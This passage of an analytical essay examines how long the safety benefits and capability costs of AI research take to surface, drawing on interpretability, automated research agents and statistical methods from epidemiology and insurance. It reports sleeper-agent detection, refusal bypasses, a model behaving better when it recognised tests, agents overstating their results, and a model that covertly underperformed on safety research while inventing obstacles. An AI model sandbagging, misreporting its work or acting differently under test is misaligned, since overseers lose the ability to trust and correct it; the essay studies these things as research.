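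A worn-out detector is a loss of safety benefit rather than a capability cost, because the model need not become any more capable. This loss also has a long lag. A detector that no longer works reports no problems, so people may notice the loss only after another check catches what it missed.

### When did interpretability start to make models safer?

Most of the early safety uses were demonstrations. Activation steering, which Baker praised in the form Team Shard developed, gave researchers a new way to control a model's behaviour. In 2024, researchers studied sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to behave badly only after a certain trigger. Standard behavioural tests missed the problem, but the models' activations revealed it, as Barez and colleagues recount. That year, another group identified a direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses harmful requests,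 and others used it to find inputs that get past the refusal. This helps attackers as well as developers looking for weaknesses.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) states that interpretability had so far produced "few tools" that made the most advanced systems safer in the real world. The review's 29 contributors included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. Developers still mostly trained, tested and monitored models without relying on an understanding of their internals, and methods based on interpretability did not yet outperform those that treat a model as a black box. But Sharkey and colleagues considered it feasible to look for signs of dangerous reasoning inside models, because even a shallow description of a model's activity might be enough to raise an alarm.

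The same review lists H3 as an example of how understanding models could help people build better components. So by early 2025, specialists could point to uses of interpretability for both capabilities and safety, but the safety uses had barely reached the most advanced models.

Practical use became more visible soon afterwards. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during safety testing before releasing the model in September 2025. When researchers suppressed internal signs that the model recognised a test, it misbehaved more often, so its good behaviour in ordinary tests had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. In January 2026, Google reported that it had put probes into public versions of Gemini to catch misuse, after working on the probes' tendency to fail on long inputs.

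Developers use these methods in practice, but this does not show how much harm the methods have prevented. An audit can reveal a problem that developers then fail to fix, and a probe in a product adds safety only if it catches something that other monitors would have missed. Probes also originated outside safety research. Barez and colleagues trace their popularity to work from about 2015 onwards that tested whether networks represented grammar and other features of language.

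In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the assumption that understanding models makes them safer as "largely untested". They see a trade-off between how little computing a method needs and how much it explains. Probes can run on large models but give only a coarse reading, while more detailed circuit analysis may need too much computing for the most advanced models. Training one set of detailed analysis tools for a 9-billion-parameter model can already take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. Steering often becomes less reliable on inputs that differ from those used to develop it.

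The survey also warns against false confidence. If researchers find no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computation, the circuit may be in the other 70%. An explanation supported by many tests can still be incomplete. Researchers have twice revised their account of how small networks learn certain mathematical operations, although each account seemed well supported when it appeared.

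### The two series of dates

The table compares the two series at the same stages of a lag.

| Stage | From induction heads to new architectures | Internal methods used for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | December 2022, with H3 | 2023 and 2024, with steering and the detection of sleeper agents |
| Working use | 2024, in hybrids with Mamba-type layers | September 2025 in an audit before release, and January 2026 in public products |
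| Visible effect | No clear effect on the most advanced models | No measured reduction in risk |

Capability uses come before safety uses at both stages that have dates. Their lead at working use is about a year or a little more, but that depends on counting hybrids that owe very little to induction heads. Without those hybrids, no capability use gets past uptake, and safety uses are the first to reach working use.

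The columns also begin with different findings. Steering grew out of the idea that models represent concepts as directions in their activations, and probes came from research on language. Induction heads inspired new architectures within a year, but none of the practical safety uses in the table depends on them. For induction heads alone, the effect on capabilities came before any safety benefit, but it was so small that nobody has measured it. This fits Baker's expectation about the order and Chan's doubts about the size of the effect.

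Goodfire's experiment produced its safety benefit and its product improvement in the same result in February 2026, as had happened with InstructGPT. Probes had been in use for about a decade by then, but the next lag could be much shorter. Goodfire expects most of the early gains to come after a model's initial training, so a developer who found that its methods worked could apply them to an existing model without waiting for a new architecture or a larger training run.

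## Does automated research shorten one lag more than the other?

AI agents now do much of the work that turns a published finding into a working method. They will shorten a finding's capability lag more than its safety lag if they are better at capability work than at safety work, or if the work they do accounts for more of the capability lag than of the safety lag.

### What agents can and cannot speed up

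Agents can already search the literature, write code and run experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two trials in which agents spent six days on the central question of a then-unpublished conference paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the paper's authors reviewed and rejected both results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* gives the scores as 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments but struggled to judge which hypothesis was worth a week of computing and when to abandon one. Automated review tools pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly carried on regardless.

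AI models are also weak at deciding which ideas matter. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with work published in the same fields in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the human research but rarely matched the concrete approaches that people pursued. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had agents propose and rank small experiments. The agents' top-ranked experiment was the most valuable one more often than a random pick, but Kanke could not show that it was a better choice than the experiment they had proposed first.

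Agents cannot shorten the wait for models dangerous enough to test a safety method on, except by helping to build those models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to build new tests.

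### The argument from ease of checking

An agent that can check its own results can try hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that work. This is the main reason to expect capability research to speed up first. A developer can quickly measure whether a model runs faster or scores higher, but nobody has a good test of whether a model behaves well because it is aligned or because it is waiting for a chance to take power.

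One forecast estimates the order in which areas of AI research will become ten times as fast as they are today. It rates five safety areas and five capability areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, then takes a weighted average. The ratings combine one person's judgments with those of three chatbots, so they are much less precise than their decimals suggest. Capability research scores 6.45 and safety research 5.21. The table shows how much each factor contributes to this 1.24-point lead.

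| Factor (higher ratings favour automation) | Safety | Capability | Added to capability's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to check | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Work is engineering more than insight | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Little risk of sabotage by misaligned AI | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies have an incentive to automate it | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Papers and code are plentiful | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
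| Tasks are short | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Progress depends little on computing power | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |

Capability research's biggest advantage is that its results are easy to check, but its need for computing power cancels most of that advantage. That need could matter more as agents take over the rest of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, helped by both agents and more computing power. It adds that computing power could become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

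The forecaster's one exception among the capability areas is better algorithms for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. These need so much computing that the area scores 5.37, below three of the safety areas. Among the safety areas, the forecaster expects the largest speed-ups in tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and in AI control (5.78), which tries to limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Both involve a lot of engineering, and companies have some interest in them. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04.

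Capability may also become harder to check. One reader of the forecast pointed out that once a model can do most week-long tasks, testing it on harder ones takes too long to guide research. Developers will then need a quicker substitute. They already have one for pre-training, which is how well a model predicts text, and they don't need one for work that only makes an existing model cheaper to run. Another reader noted that some safety research benefits from quantity even when the quality is mediocre, which is probably not true of pre-training research. For example, thousands of mediocre attempts to hide a backdoor in a program are useful for testing monitors.

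### Ten failures that agents can measure

Some safety problems already have scores that an agent can try to raise. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on agents that did this for ten of them, in a project for Anthropic's fellows programme. The ten were sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), compliance with disguised harmful requests, obedience to instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, unsupported claims, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty. For each failure, the agents worked in a loop:

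1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five researcher agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked.
3. A monitor checked the code. It rejected methods that copied a stronger model's answers or used test data.
4. The agent trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.
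5. A separate program scored the model and posted the result for all five agents, who then began again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero, which discouraged the agents from concentrating on one easy test.

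For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further checks still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and in almost all the automated conversations that tested for the same failure in new situations.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in technical safety research each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures, producing 30 ideas in all. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison is unfair to the people, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They could not see their results and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. But giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. For failures like these, publishing a good idea may therefore put the field only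 hours ahead of what agents would have achieved by themselves.

The study checked every trained model for loss of general capability with tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. It disqualified a method if the 95% confidence interval for any score lay entirely below the original model's. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, this check could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. So these fixes probably add little to capability, but they may make a model less useful, which would give companies a reason to delay using them.

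The study shows that turning a known method into a working fix can take as little as about two days when the failure is well measured and the model is small. Much of the time saved came from applying earlier findings. Almost all (98%) of the methods for sycophancy followed an approach from a 2023 paper, in which a model learns from its own answers. In a test with one run per condition, removing the literature survey cut the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference.

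An early test suggests that this is possible for larger models too. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on automated alignment audits, compared with 72% for the released model, which received Anthropic's full alignment training. But the unfinished version had already received some of Anthropic's alignment training, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

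The loop also needs a score, so it cannot address a failure that nobody has noticed, or one that was too rare in weaker models for anyone to build a test for it. Chen and colleagues add that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, in which case researchers could try far fewer ideas. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

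The same kind of loop can raise capability. PostTrainBench tests whether agents can improve an open model's performance by training it. Scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026).

### Inventing methods and choosing projects

Agents have done much worse at inventing a method than at tuning one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to develop a new training technique. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but only 15% when both methods had equal training time, because it slowed training. Claude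 Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the methods sound newer and more useful than they were. People therefore had to check everything, which uses up some of the time that automation saves. Newer models still have this problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI found it more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

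Two later models tried Epoch AI's task after probably seeing the human paper in training, but neither matched the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Agents can therefore pick up a capability finding quickly and still need a lot of time, or human help, to make it work.

Agents do better when they only have to choose the next experiment on a problem with a quick score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models and human experts to direct experiments that a separate agent carried out. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). One of the tasks was to make models resist hostile prompts, so this advantage is not confined to capability research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks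 that were easy to check.

The evidence is less encouraging for safety work that can't be scored quickly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test kept the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and their ratings were far apart. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points either way, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

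A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web, so both might do better with more time. But disagreement among the researchers is also a problem for automation, because an agent has little to learn from when experts so often disagree about which project is worth doing. Baig and colleagues estimated that the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering.

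### A model that does less on safety research

A model's behavior can also make automation less helpful for safety research than for capabilities research. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling its users. Staff had seen it invent obstacles and abandon working solutions. One project on AI sabotage made no progress for days until the researcher switched models.

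According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capability research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. At those rates, a given amount of work would take 1.6 times as long when it looked like safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

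The most likely cause of the gap is misplaced caution. Safety researchers often ask for things that look harmful out of context, such as a model trained to evade monitors. The gap nearly disappeared, falling to 0.75 percentage points, when OpenAI excluded every case in which Astra's written reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger, thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives that the written reasoning did not reveal.

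This delay may be temporary, because researchers can use another model and OpenAI can change its training. The secrecy can do more harm than the delay, because researchers who don't know that the model held back may conclude that a good safety method doesn't work and drop it.

### Which lag is shrinking faster?

Automated research is probably shortening the safety lag at least as fast as the capability lag for fixes to well-measured failures. Agents can apply these fixes within days, and the fixes in Anthropic's study had no obvious capability use. When a training method makes a model both safer and a better product, as RLHF did, automated research speeds up both uses, so neither lag clearly shrinks faster.

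Automated research is probably shortening the capability lag faster than the safety lag for general findings about how models work. Agents can improve a design based on such a finding by testing it against a benchmark, while many of the finding's safety uses depend on judgments that even experts find hard to make. New designs that need very large training runs are a partial exception, because agents can do little to reduce the cost of computing.

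The difference is greatest for methods that can only be tested on a more dangerous model. Suppose a finding's capability use takes 12 months of research, and its safety use takes 12 months of research plus a 12-month wait for such a model. If agents make the research ten times as fast, the capability lag falls from 12 months to 1.2, but the safety lag falls only from 24 months to 13.2. Faster capability research could halve the wait and bring the safety lag down to 7.2 months. But it would also bring the deadline closer, so the method might be no more likely to arrive in time.

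## How should a result be judged before both effects have surfaced?

A reviewer of a recent safety finding sees only the part of each effect that has surfaced, meaning that people can already observe it. Let *B* be the full benefit and *C* the full cost, and let F_B(*t*) and F_C(*t*) be the shares of them that have surfaced *t* years after circulation. The reviewer then sees:

observed net(*t*) = *B* × F_B(*t*) − *C* × F_C(*t*)

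Both shares eventually reach 1, so the observed net ends at *B* − *C*. Until then, the finding can look better or worse than it is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a finding has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 6 in the same units, so its final net is +4. The benefit takes four years to surface on average, and the cost takes one. Both lags are exponential, so for each effect, a constant fraction of what is still hidden surfaces each year. After *t* years, the share of an effect that has surfaced is 1 − e^(−*t*/*L*), where *L* is its average lag.

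| Years since circulation | Benefit seen | Cost seen | Observed net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 3.8 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 5.2 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 5.7 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 5.9 | +0.4 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.0 | +3.2 |
| Eventually | 10 | 6 | +4 |

The finding looks harmful for about three and a half years. If the benefit is instead 6 with a one-year lag and the cost is 10 with a four-year lag, every sign in the last column reverses, and a harmful finding looks good for just as long.

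Unequal lags do not always give the wrong sign. Soon after circulation, about *t*/*L* of each effect has surfaced, so the early sign is positive if *B* divided by its lag exceeds *C* divided by its lag. In the example, the benefit is 1.7 times as large as the cost but takes four times as long to surface, so the cost dominates at first. A benefit of 30 with the same lag would have outweighed the cost from the start. Someone who believes that a typical safety finding does ten times as much good as harm should therefore expect a misleading sign only if the benefit takes more than ten times as long to surface, as it may for a method that is not useful until models are more dangerous.

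### Correcting for the delay

A reviewer who knows what share of each effect has surfaced can divide the observed effect by that share to get the full effect. After one year, 22% of the benefit and 63% of the cost have surfaced. Dividing the observed benefit of 2.2 by 0.22 gives the full benefit of 10, and dividing the observed cost of 3.8 by 0.63 gives the full cost of 6.

Epidemiologists make the same correction early in an outbreak, when some of the patients they have counted will die later. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, divide the crude ratio of deaths to cases by the share of eventual deaths that should already have happened. While cases grow exponentially at rate *r*, and the delay from first symptoms to death is exponential with mean *T*, that share is:

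*u* = 1 / (1 + *rT*)

In a test on data from the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong up to March 27, the method estimated a fatality ratio of 18.1% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 28.1%). The ratio at the end of the outbreak was 17.2%.

Growth matters because most cases in a growing epidemic are recent. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* gives an example in which cases double every two weeks and deaths are reported three weeks after cases. The crude ratio of deaths to cases is then too low by a factor of about 2.8.

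Judging a growing research field raises the same problem. Suppose that every safety finding is like the one in the table and that the number of findings doubles every two years. By the formula for *u*, 42% of the total benefit and 74% of the total cost will have surfaced at any given time. The average surfaced benefit will be 4.2 and the average surfaced cost 4.5, so the field will look slightly harmful for as long as it grows at that rate, even though each finding is worth +4. Waiting would correct this error for a single finding, but not for a field that keeps adding new ones. A reviewer can avoid the error by counting only older findings, though these may differ from what the field produces now.

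The correction works badly when the surfaced share is small, because it magnifies errors. If the reviewer's measurement of the benefit after one year could be off by 1 unit, the corrected figure could be off by 4.5 units. After three months, when only 6% of the benefit has surfaced, the same measurement error could put the corrected figure off by 16.5 units, more than the whole benefit.

It also fails when the reviewer doesn't know the lag. In the example, a reviewer who assumes an average benefit lag of two years instead of four estimates the benefit at 5.6 and concludes that the finding is slightly harmful. One who assumes eight years estimates the benefit at 18.8. Nishiura and colleagues faced this problem in 2009, when two of 399 confirmed American swine flu patients had died. Their main estimate of the fatality ratio was 1.23%, but plausible assumptions about the delay gave estimates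 from 0.81% to 4.48%.

Epidemiologists could estimate the delay from earlier outbreaks. Safety research has only a few past findings to draw on, and these are biased towards short lags because nobody can measure the lag of an effect that has not yet surfaced. The benefit Christiano most hoped for from RLHF, for example, is missing from any average of known lags. A reviewer who relies on such an average will overestimate how much of a slow effect has already surfaced, and so correct too little for the delay.

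### Relying on prior expectations

Insurers have a more cautious method for the same problem. They must set money aside for accidents that have already happened but whose full cost they don't yet know. They can scale up the claims reported so far, but a single large claim then distorts the result. In 1972, Bornhuetter and Ferguson, in *The Actuary and IBNR*, recommended a different approach for thin or volatile data, which uses prior expectations for the part that has not yet emerged:

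estimate = observed so far + (1 − surfaced share) × prior expectation

In their invented example, an insurer expects $7.6 million in claims from one year's accidents, and 60.6% of the total normally emerges by the end of that year. The insurer sets aside the other 39.4%, or about $3 million, regardless of what has been reported. If it scaled up the reported claims instead, an unexpected early claim for $1 million would add $650,000 to the reserve, even if that claim had no bearing on future ones.

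The same method makes the illustrative finding easier to judge. If the reviewer expected a benefit of 6 before seeing any results, the estimate after one year is 2.2 plus 78% of 6, or 6.9. This is below the true value of 10 because the expectation was too low, but it depends much less on the assumed lag. A lag of two years gives 5.9 and a lag of eight gives 7.5, compared with 5.6 and 18.8 from simple division.

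This estimate is a weighted average of the scaled-up data and the prior expectation (*A new perspective from a Dirichlet model for forecasting outstanding liabilities*, 2019). The weight on the data is the share already observed (*Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving*, 2026). In the example, that weight is 22% after one year and 71% after five. A judgment of a year-old finding with a slow benefit therefore depends mostly on what the reviewer already believed. Two reviewers with different expectations can disagree about the same record for years without either making a mistake.

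Bornhuetter and Ferguson advised insurers to assume high losses when they could not predict them accurately. A similarly cautious reviewer would start by assuming a high capability cost and a low safety benefit.

### What silence proves

If nobody has seen any capability cost, dividing by the surfaced share is no help, because zero divided by any share is still zero. The reviewer can instead ask how likely it is that a real cost would still be hidden. Let *p* be the probability, before any evidence, that a finding has a serious cost, and let *s* be the chance that such a cost would not have surfaced yet. After a period of silence, the probability becomes:

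*ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*)

With exponential lags, *s* is e^(−*t*/*L*). The table starts from a 20% probability, again purely for illustration.

| Average lag of the cost | After 2 years of silence | After 5 years of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 0.2% |
| 2 years | 8% | 2% |
| 4 years | 13% | 7% |
| 8 years | 16% | 12% |

Two years without any sign of a cost are strong evidence against one that would normally surface within a year, but they hardly change the probability of one that normally takes eight years. The probability of that slower cost falls to 3% only after 16 years without a sign of it.

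When no cost has appeared yet, a reviewer who doesn't know how long costs take to surface learns more about that lag than about whether a cost exists. Suppose that lags of one year and eight years seem equally likely at first. After two years with no visible cost, the probability of a serious cost has fallen only to 10%, but the chance that such a cost would have the eight-year lag has risen from 50% to 85%. People who cite the lack of visible costs as evidence that a line of research is harmless are therefore mostly ruling out costs that surface quickly.

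The calculation also assumes that somebody will notice the cost when it arrives. A company that uses a published idea in an unreleased model may never say so. If there is an even chance that anyone outside will ever connect the cost with the finding, two years without a reported cost, given a one-year lag, lower the probability to 12% rather than 3%. Waiting longer will never lower it below 11%.

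Nishiura and colleagues worked out a similar limit for swine flu in 2009. By April 21, there had been 42 confirmed American cases and no deaths. Because so many of these cases were recent, they provided about as much evidence as 13 cases with known outcomes. The fatality ratio could still have been as high as 21%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Measuring capability at publication

Reviewers can avoid some of the wait by looking for early signs of each effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers who present a safety method should report how much it improves its safety metric and how much it changes scores that track general capability. For an image classifier, one such score could be accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. If capability rises too, the researchers should show that the balance between safety and capability has improved.

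This requires a safety metric that measures something other than capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a paper that Hendrycks and Mazeika also worked on, tested whether common safety benchmarks do. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard capability tests, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.
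2. They used principal component analysis to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree.

They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

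| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
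| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Small differences in design can greatly affect how closely a benchmark does so. Two common measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had correlations with accuracy of 95.5% and 20.1% in language models. The first, the Brier score, improves whenever a model gets more answers right, even if its confidence is no better calibrated.

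These correlations help show which gains on a safety score would have come anyway as models became more capable. Sycophancy got worse with capability, so a method that reduces it addresses a problem that ordinary progress was not solving. But the results may not hold for current models, because Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 and earlier. They recommend repeating the analysis as training methods change.

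The study compares models and benchmarks, so it does not show what effect any particular finding has. A method could raise a model's ETHICS score without making it more capable, even though the two usually rise together. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation with capabilities does not show that a benchmark measures anything important.

Even a careful measurement at publication covers only the method's effect on the model the researchers test. It can reveal a direct insight, but not an idea that later inspires someone else. The work on induction heads offered no method for improving models, so a test at publication would have missed its part in motivating H3. It would also miss the time a measuring tool saves engineers, because the tool has no effect on the model it measures.

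The choice of tests can also hide how much a safety result advances capabilities. A reviewer who judged InstructGPT only by the standard tests on which it initially did worse would have recorded a small loss of capability. In the same paper, contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs, which was a much better sign of ChatGPT's later success.

### Predicting late effects from early ones

Economists have a more formal way to use early signs. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes into a prediction of a long-term one. They use one set of data to learn how the early outcomes predict the late one, and an experiment to measure how a treatment changes the early outcomes. In the simplest case, the estimated long-term effect is:

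estimated effect = γ₁ΔS₁ + γ₂ΔS₂ + …

Here ΔS is the treatment's effect on an early outcome, and γ is how strongly that outcome predicts the late outcome when the other early outcomes stay the same.

Athey and colleagues tested whether early outcomes could be used to estimate the long-term effect of a job-training programme in Riverside, California. Its participants had been followed for nine years, so the estimate could be compared with the measured effect, which was a rise of 6.4 percentage points in average employment over that period. They estimated that figure from the first few quarters in Riverside, using data from three other places to learn how early outcomes predicted later employment.

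| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect, while the simple average was nearly twice as large because the programme's early gains later faded. But after one quarter, the index was much less accurate than the simple average. It took the full nine years of data to confirm that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a "library" of indices that have passed such tests, so that later studies of similar programmes can use them without waiting for long-term results.

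The method relies on three assumptions, all of which are hard to satisfy for safety findings. *Unconfoundedness* requires a fair comparison between people who received the treatment and people who did not. Riverside assigned people at random, but we cannot compare our world with one in which nobody published the RLHF papers. *Surrogacy* requires that the whole long-term effect pass through the early outcomes researchers measured. Benchmark scores and early adoption would not capture the effect of a stranger who reads a paper and has a different idea. *Comparability* requires that early outcomes predict late ones in the new case as they did in the old data. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements, which may predict purchases when the advertisements are informative but not when they are clickbait. Researchers cannot test these three assumptions with the data the method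 normally uses.

An early sign can even point in the wrong direction, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can happen when a hidden factor affects both the early and the late outcome. For instance, papers from a famous laboratory may get more citations and more use in later safety systems just because more people follow that laboratory. Citations would then predict safety benefits, but a paper that attracted citations for another reason, such as its commercial promise, might bring none.

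### How often do early signs mislead?

Large online companies have the most experience with this problem, because they run thousands of experiments a year and want to know the long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time, and that published work exaggerates how often they do because reversals make better stories. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

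That is some reason to trust early results, but the comparison makes them look more reliable than they are for safety research. Netflix compared the same outcomes at two dates, six weeks apart, whereas the cost and benefit of a safety finding are different effects that arrive by different routes. The reversals that platforms do see are closer to the safety case. Facebook weakened its rules against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active, because their loss of interest took longer to appear than the extra clicks.

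The participants also agreed that an early measure works best for experiments of the same class as those used to validate it. It can fail once people aim for it directly, for example by sending notifications every seven days to raise activity on the seventh day. If the safety field rewarded low scores on a capability test at publication, that measure could fail in the same way, because researchers could choose tests on which their method shows no gain.

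Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate an early measure without some long-term results. The histories of RLHF and induction heads provide a few such results for capability costs, but there are none for reductions in catastrophic risk. No early measure of that benefit has therefore passed the kind of test that the job-training index did.

### Five harmless papers and a sixth

Hobbhahn and Chan warned that a few harmless minor results are weak evidence that a major one will be harmless. Similarly, according to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms have little long-term data on experiments with very large effects because they tend to stop those experiments early.

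Suppose that 99 findings in 100 have a capability cost of 1 and the other has a cost of 1,000, so the average is about 11. A researcher who publishes five findings has a 95% chance of publishing no high-cost finding. In that case, the researcher will see an average cost of 1, about an eleventh of the true average, even after every effect has surfaced. A researcher would have to publish 69 findings to have an even chance of including a high-cost one.

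Five harmless papers would be weak evidence even if all findings were alike. The method that Nishiura and colleagues used for an outbreak without deaths gives an upper limit of 45% on the chance of harm per paper. If only 40% of any harm would have surfaced by now, the five papers count as two, and the limit rises to 78%.

A new paper is better judged by its own result than by how earlier papers turned out. The relevant questions are how general the result is, who could use it and how much they would gain. The benefits of safety research can be as uneven as its capability costs. If one safety finding in a hundred produces most of the benefit, someone who has followed only five will probably conclude that the field achieves very little.

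## How should the lags change what is funded and worked on?

Funders and researchers have to choose projects before the effects on either safety or capabilities appear. For them, a lag changes how valuable a finding is, as well as how valuable it seems, because effects that arrive after the deadline do not count.

Suppose that the deadline arrives at a constant rate of *h* per year, so the expected wait is 1/*h* years. Suppose also that an effect has an exponential lag with an average of *m* years, as in the earlier examples. The effect then arrives before the deadline with probability:

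share of value kept = (1/*m*) / (1/*m* + *h*) = 1 / (1 + *hm*)

Take the same illustrative finding as before, with a benefit of 10 that takes four years on average and a cost of 6 that takes one. Its value is:

value = 10 / (1 + 4*h*) − 6 / (1 + *h*)

| Expected deadline | Benefit kept | Cost kept | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 years | 3.3 | 4.0 | −0.7 |
| 3.5 years | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 |
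| 5 years | 5.6 | 5.0 | +0.6 |
| 10 years | 7.1 | 5.5 | +1.7 |
| 20 years | 8.3 | 5.7 | +2.6 |

The finding is worth having only if *h* is below about 0.29, meaning the expected deadline is more than 3.5 years away. At *h* = 0.29, the chance that the deadline falls within the next year is about 25%. If the sizes and lags are swapped, every sign in the last column reverses, and the finding is worth having only if the expected deadline is less than 3.5 years away. If superintelligence is the deadline, Christiano's one-in-three chance of it arriving within a year corresponds to an *h* of about 0.41, and the finding in the table is worth about −0.5.

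For a benefit *B* with average lag *L*_B and a cost *C* with average lag *L*_C, the break-even rate is:

*h* = (*B* − *C*) / (*C* × *L*_B − *B* × *L*_C)

A finding that does more good than harm has a break-even rate only if *B*/*L*_B is smaller than *C*/*L*_C. The same condition makes its early record misleading. A benefit of 30 with the same four-year lag would be worth having at any deadline.

### What the formula leaves out

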